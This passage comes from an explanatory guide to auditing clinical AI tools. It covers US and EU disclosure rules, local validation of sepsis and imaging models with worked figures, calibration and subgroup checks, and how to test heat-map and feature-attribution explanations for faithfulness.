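MDCG lists models that a hospital builds for its own use as outside the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices, because no notified body assesses them. Under the device regulations, the hospital is still expected to document their design and performance. The auditor has to get the documents that an outside provider would otherwise supply from the hospital's own data scientists, who may have left.

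### The US rule on source attributes

In the United States, the closest thing to a mandatory model card came from the rules for certifying electronic health record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so developers have a strong reason to comply. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

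HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of the details an audit needs, including the developer and source of funding, the release and revision dates, the intended and out-of-scope uses, the use of demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* adds measured performance and the schedule for updates and fairness checks. Together these covered most of what an auditor needs to know about a model, but they did not include records of individual outputs. The rule also applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified product, so a model that a hospital bought separately could come with none of this information.

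The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, promoted the rule at first. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, ONC proposed withdrawing the requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

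ONC has now finalised that withdrawal in a rule known as HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). ONC abandoned most of the other removals it had proposed and kept 39 of the 60 certification criteria unchanged, but it removed all the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It also removed the annual review of this documentation, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

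Developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a reason to doubt the attributes improved daily care, but it is a poor measure of their value to an audit, which needs them only after something has gone wrong. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members would have been the main readers, asked ONC to keep the requirement.

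Developers can keep a function after it is no longer required for certification, so many hospitals may still find the attributes in their software for a while. Hospitals should save a dated copy of the attributes for each tool before an update deletes them. The National Law Review article also warns that customer contracts, device regulation and non-discrimination law may still impose duties on developers. Hospitals have their own non-discrimination duties when they use decision-support tools, and ONC had promoted the source attributes partly to help hospitals meet those duties.

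### The FDA's independent-review test

US device law gives some developers another reason to disclose how a tool works. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet all four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or other measuring device.
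2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so it is a device even if it clearly explains its results. A tool that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's recorded laboratory results and allergies could qualify if it showed the doctor those results and the guideline it used.

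The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains the fourth condition. The FDA looks for a plain-language account of the software's intended use, inputs, underlying logic and data, and validation results. The doctor should also be able to see patient-specific gaps, such as a missing laboratory value. Proprietary algorithms are not exempt from the condition. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA will not enforce device requirements for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

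The test helps a doctor judge a recommendation while she is deciding. It does not require a log, so a tool can pass without recording which version made the recommendation. The FDA also does not review exempt software before sale, so the auditor has only the developer's account of how well it works. If that account lacks the detail a professional needs to review the recommendation, the auditor has grounds to question both the output and the exemption.

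### How much providers publish

For software that the FDA does review, the agency publishes a summary of each clearance, which is often the only document an outsider can get. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023. Of these summaries, 323 omitted the study design, 368 the training sample size, and 660 any demographic information. Only 166 reported sensitivity and 152 specificity, so a typical summary lacks the figures an auditor needs to calculate the positive predictive value for the disputed X-ray.

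*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (Mehta and colleagues, 2025) scored 1,012 devices on a 17-point transparency scale. The average score was 3.3. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK issued principles of good machine-learning practice in 2021.

Both studies measured what the public can read. Manufacturers may have given the FDA or their customers much more, so someone may have done a test that the public summary omits, but a patient's expert cannot find out without the manufacturer's help. In the EU, the expert will often find even less, because the device regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, which excludes much diagnostic software.

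### When a provider refuses

A hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) expects contracts to replace many of the certification duties that ONC removed, and advises health care providers to review their licences and service agreements. For an audit, the useful terms are these:

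- the provider's items in the audit file, delivered before the software goes live and again with each update;
- notice before any change to the model or its default threshold;
- access to the raw scores as well as the labels;
- retention of old versions, so that somebody can run a disputed case again;
- logs that last as long as the patient's medical record;
- permission to test the software independently and to publish the results.

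Keeping old versions is harder when a language model runs on its provider's servers, because the provider can change or retire it. Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, conclude that open-source models are easier to audit because a hospital can run them locally and keep its own logs. They add that proprietary models tend to be better at complex reasoning and at following strict output formats.

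If a provider says that the documents are confidential, the hospital can propose that an independent expert inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The expert works best with narrow questions, such as "Does version 2.3 score this film below 0.50?", which can be answered without revealing source code. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a national authority can also demand the technical documentation and the logs under the provider's control. The authority must keep them confidential, so a patient who complains may get an investigation without seeing the evidence.

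The remaining option is to do without the tool. The governance handbook *ONC HTI-1* told hospitals to require the source attributes for every clinical AI tool bought for use with certified records, and warned that a provider's failure to supply them transfers risk to the hospital. It also argued that such a provider breaches the certification rules. That argument lapses with HTI-5, but the hospital still bears the risk. A hospital can suspend a tool already in use, and a clinician can disregard an output whose basis she cannot establish. The auditor should record each refusal in the file, and the conclusion it prevents her from drawing.

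A provider's refusal to supply information does not always justify giving up a useful tool. A hospital can measure subgroup performance on its own patients without the provider's help, and can often work out the threshold from a series of scores and labels. But it cannot recover an old version of the tool that only the provider holds, or find out how the training data was labelled. If the provider will not supply these, and the tool's errors could seriously harm patients, the hospital should not buy it.

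## Testing the model on local patients

A provider's test results describe other hospitals' patients, so a hospital has to test a model on its own patients to learn how often it is right for them. An auditor judging one disputed output needs the same figures. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general method for auditing AI to this work, with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. It divides the tasks between developers, who can change the model, and users, who cannot. A hospital is usually a user, and it can control where and how staff rely on the model.

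### The question and the reference standard

The hospital first writes down a question specific enough to have a clear answer, such as "Does a score of 6 or more identify the adults on our wards who will develop sepsis, before their doctors start treating it?" (Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection.) The hospital then chooses a *reference standard*, the ground truth against which it will judge the scores.

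The definition of sepsis used in a test can change the result a great deal. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals run inside their Epic health record software. They compared the same scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three accepted definitions of sepsis, and counted 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

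A model can also predict its target well when the target is wrong. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that it predicted the cost of patients' care, not how ill they were. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Black patients in the very-high-risk group had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

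An auditor would have had to compare these scores with how ill patients were to see the bias, because a comparison with later costs could have made the algorithm look accurate. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84%.

Sepsis labels have a milder version of the same problem. The Sepsis-3 definition, which most researchers use, counts only patients for whom someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both miss a patient's sepsis, the test counts the case as a correct negative. A hospital can look for these patients by having a clinician read a sample of records from people who died or went to intensive care without a sepsis label.

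### A local sample and a silent run

The sample should consist of consecutive patients from the places where staff will use the model, and none of them should have been in its training data. The mix of patients can affect the AUROC. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.89 overall, but 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, most of whom were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients should use the figure for that group.

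In a *silent run*, also called shadow mode, the model scores real patients but the clinicians treating them don't see the outputs. This prevents alerts from affecting the outcome they are meant to predict. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, could not avoid this effect because the four US health systems they studied depended on the alerts. They warn that the effect may have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version went live.

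A hospital can do a silent run without a large research project. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the UK's National Health Service that local governance teams could approve as a service evaluation, with staff reviewing the outputs afterwards. In the US, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the review board must still decide whether the software is a medical device. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that health care has no formal guidance on silent evaluation. The hospital therefore has to write its own protocol, and should set the threshold, the reference standard and the subgroups before anyone sees the results.

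### Predictive value at the threshold in use

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients and 7% of them develop sepsis. At the threshold in use, the model has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 231 | 1,581 | 1,812 |
| No alert | 469 | 7,719 | 8,188 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,812 alerts, 231 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 13%. Staff deal with nearly seven false alerts for every true one. The patients without an alert are just as important for an audit. Of these 8,188 patients, 469 (5.7%) have sepsis, compared with 7% of all admissions, so the absence of an alert gives a doctor almost no reason to feel reassured.

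*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found similar rates for the first version of the Epic model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its AUROC was 0.63. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients it could most plausibly have helped.

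Epic disputed the study. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it could only have increased the share of missed cases, already two thirds. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

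Later studies of the first version also raised doubts about timing. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the median alert in two county emergency departments in Texas came zero minutes before sepsis began. In another Michigan study, reported by HealthITAnalytics, accuracy fell to around 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was partly picking up signs that doctors already thought the patient had sepsis. A local test should therefore also calculate the figures using only scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis.

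In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. The results are better, though most alerts are still false.

| Study | Version and place | AUROC per stay | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2021) | First version, Michigan | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Second version, adapted locally, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
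| Dutta and colleagues | Second version, trained locally, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second version, not adapted, Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The last column depends on each study's threshold and on how common sepsis was, so it can't be used to rank the hospitals. The comparison between versions is more reliable because Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients in their 2026 study. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site. The second version also still performed reasonably well when they counted only scores from before doctors had acted.

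Their results also show why a hospital cannot copy another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. The threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at the first system and more than 60% at the second.

An auditor should also check which patients a study left out. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

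The results also depend on whether the test counts hospital stays or individual predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for days has hundreds of chances to trigger an alert. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. Counting one result per stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. Checking each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences. The per-stay method ignores false alerts in patients who develop sepsis much later, and patients without sepsis tend to go home before they can trigger many.

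### Calibration

A model can rank patients well and still give misleading numbers. To check calibration, the hospital groups past scores into bands and compares the average score in each band with the share of patients in that band who had the disease.

The chest X-ray has a score of 0.81. If the hospital has 120 earlier films with scores between 0.75 and 0.85, and 54 of those patients had pneumonia, a score of 0.81 means about a 45% chance of pneumonia for this hospital's patients. The hospital can tell its radiologists this, or show them the 45% instead of the score. It has to redo the calculation when the mix of patients changes, because calibration can fail even if the model still ranks patients well by risk.

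Some scores are not meant to be probabilities. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their data, no threshold produced alerts that were right more than half the time. A hospital could keep clinicians from mistaking a score of 90 for near-certainty by printing the observed rate beside the score.

### Subgroups, scanners and sample size

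The hospital then repeats the calculations by age, sex, ethnicity and ward, and, for imaging software, by scanner or camera. It needs the sensitivity and specificity for each group at the threshold in use, because a model can have a good AUROC for a group and still miss many cases or raise many false alerts at that threshold. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, patients under 34 had an AUROC of 0.87, slightly better than average. But few of them reached the threshold of 25, so the model caught only 35% of their sepsis cases, compared with 67% in patients over 69. In the older group, the model raised false alerts for about a third of patients without sepsis.

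Small groups give uncertain answers. Tuttle and colleagues recorded 77 sepsis cases among Black patients, and the model caught 59.7% of them, or 46. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity *p* measured on *n* cases is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a range of 49% to 71% for sensitivity in Black patients. Sensitivity in white patients was 63.1%, so the data are consistent with equal performance, but also with a model that catches far fewer cases in Black patients. Narrowing the range to 10 points either way requires about 92 patients with the disease, and narrowing it to 5 points requires about 370. The 77 cases came from 4,015 stays over eleven weeks, so collecting 370 at that rate would take about a year.

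For rare conditions, collecting enough cases would take any hospital too long. Civio's *Mole or cancer?* (2025), an investigation of medical algorithms in Spain, describes a skin cancer model that dermatologists in Seville were developing. The dermatologists said they see only two or three melanomas a year on palms, on soles or under nails, which is the most common type in Black people. They estimated that collecting enough for training would take about 50 years, so they left these cancers out and told users not to apply the model to them. A hospital that cannot test a model on a group of patients can likewise tell users not to apply it to that group.

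### Quantus Skin

Civio's main subject was Quantus Skin, an algorithm that estimates whether a mole is cancerous. The Basque health service, Osakidetza, planned to have family doctors send dermatologists the algorithm's estimate and a photograph, to help decide which patients to see first. Osakidetza had awarded a €1.6 million contract for imaging algorithms, and the contract required a sensitivity and specificity of at least 85%.

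The company, Transmural Biotech, had obtained promising results in a study of online images. Dermatologists at a Madrid hospital and university researchers then tested the algorithm on patients, with the company's funding and technical help. Its sensitivity for melanoma was 69.1% and its specificity was 80.2%, so it missed almost one melanoma in three and flagged about one harmless mole in five. When Civio asked Osakidetza about the shortfall against the contract, the service did not address it, but said it was still testing the algorithm and would decide based on the results.

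The company's chief executive blamed photographs taken without following the instructions, and said that family doctors in the Basque trials had the same difficulty. But the photographers in Madrid were dermatologists who specialise in such images, so if he is right, the algorithm could do even worse in family practice. Only a test with photographs taken by family doctors would measure that.

He also pointed to the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. This measure makes almost any test for a rare disease look good. If 2% of the moles were melanomas, Quantus Skin's negative predictive value would be 99.2%, but a program that called every mole harmless would still reach 98%.

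The developers had trained the algorithm on about 56,000 images from a public collection of mostly fair-skinned patients, and then on 513 patients from the Madrid hospital, all white. It will probably do worse on darker skin, but the Madrid researchers did not measure this and named it as a major limitation. Civio cites another company's skin algorithm whose accuracy fell from 70% to 17% on people with dark skin. The Basque government nevertheless stated in its register that Quantus Skin needed no measures to promote equality. If a dark-skinned patient receives a negative output, an auditor can say that nobody has produced evidence that it is reliable for him, which justifies a second examination.

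### Reading the errors one by one

Percentages show how often a model fails but rarely why. A clinician should review every false positive and missed case, or a random sample if there are too many, and look for what they have in common. Liu and colleagues call such a pattern a *failure mode*, a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions.

A paediatric radiologist in Barcelona told Civio that when his team tried an adult chest X-ray model on children, it marked the thymus as suspicious. This gland is large in young children and shrinks later, so the model had not learned to treat its size in children as normal. A radiologist who knows this can discount such outputs at once, which she could not do from the error rate alone. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes an audit of a model for detecting hip fractures, in which Oakden-Rayner and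 colleagues found several failure modes and a lower sensitivity at the threshold they had fixed in advance.

The reader should note a likely cause for each error. Users can prevent a badly positioned film or a misread screen, but they can only work around a weakness in the model itself. Some apparent errors will turn out to be mistakes in the reference standard. Dutta and colleagues checked 35 records at random to confirm that their database queries had identified sepsis correctly, a precaution that takes little effort.

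Liu and colleagues would also count a correct output as an error if the model reached it in a flawed way, such as by detecting skin cancer from a surgeon's pen marks. Reading the cases can raise this suspicion, but confirming it usually requires testing the model on altered images.

### Stopping and retesting

Before the hospital starts using the model, it should decide what would make it stop. Liu and colleagues recommend setting "hard stop thresholds" in advance for high-risk situations. Without such thresholds, staff tend to explain away each month of poor performance.

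A rule for suspending the model has to allow for chance. If a hospital sees 50 sepsis cases a month and the model's sensitivity was 60% in the silent run, the hospital should expect the model to catch about 30 of them. If the model is still working as before, it will catch 22 or fewer in less than 2% of months. The hospital could suspend the alerts whenever the count is that low, until somebody has found the reason. Other events, such as scores appearing in the wrong patient's record, should stop use immediately. The rule should specify who can switch the model off and how staff will look for sepsis while it is off.

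A hospital should test the model again after an update, because the update can change what the scores mean. A hospital that moved from the first Epic version to the second and kept the old threshold of 6 would have received very many alerts. At Mass General Brigham, even a threshold of 9 flagged 21% of visits. The most efficient check is to keep a fixed set of past cases, including known errors, and run it through both versions. The hospital should list every patient whose output switched between positive and negative, because the model can fail different people even when the totals stay the same. A new scanner, laboratory system or treatment protocol can also make the old results obsolete.

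### What a hospital without data scientists can do

A small hospital can do much of this with a spreadsheet and a clinician's time. The clinician reads the records for 100 consecutive alerts and counts how many patients had the condition. If 13 did, the positive predictive value is 13%, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 20%. This estimate is precise enough for the hospital to tell staff that most alerts are false.

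Missed cases are harder to find. The clinician can use discharge diagnoses or transfers to intensive care to identify patients who had sepsis, then check whether the model flagged them in time. This probably overstates the model's sensitivity, because patients found this way tend to be severe cases, which are easier to detect. She could also read the records of 100 patients without an alert, but even if she found no sepsis, the true rate among such patients could still be as high as 3%. That would mean about 245 missed cases among the 8,188 patients without an alert in the worked example.

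Several small hospitals can also agree on one protocol and combine their results. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, each health system analysed its own data and shared no patient records with the others. Combining results gives larger subgroups, but each hospital should still compare its own alerts with the combined figure. A radiologist at Bellvitge hospital, outside Barcelona, told Civio that software developed at a hospital in the city centre would not work at his, or vice versa.

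## Heat maps and feature scores: how they work and how to test them

Developers offer explanation methods to show why a model gave one X-ray a score of 0.81, which local testing does not show. Most of these methods produce either a *heat map*, an image overlay marking the regions that the method scores as influential, or a *feature attribution*, a numerical estimate of how much each input changed the output. Two methods can give quite different results for the same X-ray because they calculate different things, so an auditor needs to know which method produced the explanation in the file. She then has to test the explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what determined the output.

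### Gradients

The simplest method asks how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

g_i = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

The model gives an input x a score S(x), and x_i is one part of that input, such as a pixel or a laboratory value. The gradient g_i is the rate at which the score changes when x_i changes slightly and everything else stays the same. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, and the heat map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

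A gradient can be zero for the very feature that produced the score. Suppose a sepsis model's predicted risk rises with blood lactate up to 4 mmol/L and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a small change makes no difference, so lactate gets a gradient of zero. *Integrated gradients* avoids this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a *baseline* input to the real one:

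IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i] dα

The baseline b stands for the absence of the feature, such as a black image or a normal laboratory result, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient's values. With a baseline lactate of 1, the path passes through the range where the risk rises, so lactate gets credit.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces the smooth red and yellow patches that most clinicians know. It works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a coarse grid of numbers before they calculate a score. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a common network of this kind, DenseNet-121. It turns an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels into a grid of 10 × 10 positions with 1,024 channels, each of which responds to a different learned pattern. The calculation has four steps:

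1. Run the image through the network and keep A_k(u,v), the value of channel k at grid position (u,v).
2. Give each channel a weight, a_k = (1/HW) × Σ ∂z / ∂A_k(u,v), where z is the score for the finding before its conversion to a probability, H and W are the height and width of the grid, and the sum runs over all positions.
3. Add up the weighted channels at each position and set negative totals to zero: L(u,v) = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k(u,v)).
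4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it.

The map has smooth patches because it is enlarged from a grid of only 100 positions, which is too coarse to trace the edge of a small nodule. The map also omits evidence against the finding, because step 3 removes negative values.

DenseNet-121 averages the grid and applies a single linear layer to get the score. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the values in the full map, before step 3 removes any, therefore add up to a fixed multiple of the score minus a constant. A large amount of heat just reflects a high score, so only its location is new information.

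### Masking

A tester can also cover part of the image, run the model again and record the change:

d_R = S(x) − S(x with region R replaced)

If covering the lower right lung reduces the score from 0.81 to 0.30, that region gets a value of 0.51. Repeating this across the X-ray produces a heat map. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals, so a hospital can use this method on a commercial product that returns raw scores. The product Basar and colleagues tested returned only positive or negative, so the method would detect a change only when covering a region pushed the score across the threshold.

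The result depends on what replaces the covered region. Innani and colleagues warn that a solid patch on a microscope slide looks unlike any tissue and distorts the result. Methods that use random masks can also need thousands of model runs for one slide. Masking is also less reliable when either of two signs of disease, such as two cloudy areas, is enough for a high score. Covering one at a time changes the score little, so both appear unimportant.

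### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model with a simple equation that holds only near one case. For an image, it divides the picture into M segments, makes many copies with random segments masked, and gets the model's score for each copy. It then finds the weights w that minimise:

Σ_j π_j × [S(x_j) − (w_0 + w_1 z_j1 + … + w_M z_jM)]²

In this formula, x_j is copy j, and z_jm is 1 if segment m is visible in that copy and 0 if it is masked. The factor π_j gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The weight w_m is the importance of segment m, and w_0 is a constant. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 masked copies for each explanation.

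Because the copies are random, a second run can give different weights. The equation may also fit badly, because it only adds separate contributions and cannot represent a model that gives a high score only when two segments are visible together. An auditor should ask for several runs and for a measure of how well the equation reproduced the model's scores.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In a medical model, the players are the patient's features and the payout is the difference between his predicted risk and a baseline risk:

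φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

Here φ_i is the credit for feature i, n is the number of features, and T runs through every set of features without i, including the empty set. |T| is the number of features in T, and v(T) is the predicted risk when the features in T have the patient's values and all others have baseline values. The formula averages the effect of adding feature i over every possible order of adding the features.

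Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 for a patient with neither raised lactate nor high age, 0.30 with raised lactate alone, 0.20 with high age alone, and 0.60 with both. If lactate is added first, it raises the risk by 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30). If it is added after age, it raises the risk by 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60). Its average contribution is 0.30. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so it averages 0.20. Together, the two averages account for the full difference of 0.50 between the lowest and highest predictions.

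On their own, lactate and age add 0.20 and 0.10 to the risk. Another 0.20 arises only because the patient has both, and the method splits that part equally between them. A doctor would want to know about this combined effect, but the two feature scores don't show it.

The credit also depends on the baseline. The patient, the model and the four predictions are the same in every row of this table:

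| Baseline patient | Baseline risk | Credit to lactate | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, normal lactate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Old, normal lactate | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Younger, raised lactate | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. But if a patient complains that a model penalised him for his age, a hospital could compare him with other old patients and truthfully report that age contributed nothing. The auditor should insist on seeing the baseline and repeat the analysis with at least one other.

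The number of sets of features doubles with each added feature, so 30 features give more than a billion sets. SHAP methods approximate the answer, often by averaging over a baseline sample of real cases. Chapagai and colleagues used 50 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the model's training data. A hospital that wants to know why a patient's score is high compared with the rest of its population should draw the sample from its own patients.

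### What a highlighted region means

Suppose the heat map for the disputed X-ray is red over the old scar. If the map is faithful, the radiologist can conclude that the score was sensitive to that region, but not that the model mistook the scar for pneumonia. That region also contains lung tissue, blood vessels, a rib and perhaps a wire from a heart monitor, and the map does not show which of them raised the score. It also does not show whether the score is right, since there could be real consolidation next to the scar.

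A heat map is more useful to an expert when it is red over something that cannot be disease, such as a letter the radiographer placed on the film. This suggests a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The expert would still have to remove the letter and see whether the score falls.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) mainly argues that explanations are least dependable where clinicians most want them, in decisions about one patient. It responds to claims that explanations would win health workers' trust and make a model's decisions transparent, arguing that current methods fail in ways that cause problems for individual decisions. It recommends rigorous testing inside and outside the hospital where the model was developed as a more direct way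 to get what people want from explanations, and cautions against making explainability a condition for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic and colleagues, also opposes such a requirement. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues describe what users get as "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

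Innani and colleagues accept that explanations are not always necessary, but consider them a strong contributor to trust, especially when a tool is new, the stakes are high or a regulator is reviewing it. They also consider explanations useful for analysing failures. Their point about failures is more convincing than their point about trust. If heat maps highlight the same corner of 200 films, an engineer can investigate why. But a radiologist may trust a wrong output more because its map looks sensible.

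Another reply is that validation justifies using a model on a population but does not show whether the output for one patient was wrong. European law also requires an explanation for some automated decisions, whether or not a good method exists. Neither reply makes heat maps more reliable, but both are reasons to find out which explanations are reliable.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), whose many authors include Ghassemi, goes further and argues that most such explanations are in effect a second, simpler model of the first. If the second model were completely faithful, the paper argues, the first would no longer be a black box, so the explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The paper recommends that experts verify outputs instead, though it accepts that explanation tools help with debugging. Its argument works well against LIME,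 which does build a second model, but is weaker against masking. If covering a region lowers the score by 0.51, that drop is a true measurement of the model, though far from a complete account of it.

### Randomising the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Replacing them with random numbers removes what the model learned about pneumonia, so a faithful heat map should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using networks that classified photographs, items of clothing and handwritten digits. They randomised each network one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after.

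Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps however much of the network the researchers had randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. The result for integrated gradients was less clear. On a photograph of a bird, the positive and negative values no longer matched the originals after several rounds of randomisation, but the bird's shape was still visible, so a person judging by eye could have accepted the map.

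Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If a method gives similar maps for such a network and one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain anything about the link between an image and its diagnosis.

An auditor usually needs the provider's help with these tests, because they require the weights or the training data. The provider can draw new random weights or, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, shuffle the trained weights within a layer. The auditor should ask which the provider did, since *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the choice affects the result. Failing a test is a good reason to discard a method, but passing proves much less, because a map can depend on the weights and still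 explain them poorly.

### Deleting the highlighted region

In a *deletion test*, the auditor removes the pixels that the map ranks as most important and measures how the model's score changes. Suppose removing the top 10% of pixels lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.35, while removing a random 10% lowers it only to 0.74. The map has then identified pixels that affect the score more than random ones do. The auditor needs the random comparison because removing any pixels damages the image, which can itself lower the score.

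*Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* shows how to run a *deletion test* on photographs of the retina. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the retina's average colour in twenty steps and plots the model's score. An *insertion test* starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. For a good heat map, the area under the curve should be low for deletion, because the score falls early, and high for insertion. For X-rays and CT scans, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 imaging studies, recommends five to ten steps when time is short. It also reports that there are still few standard ways to evaluate explanations.

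The tests do not always agree. *StoneXAI-Net* applied them to a model that detects kidney stones on CT scans:

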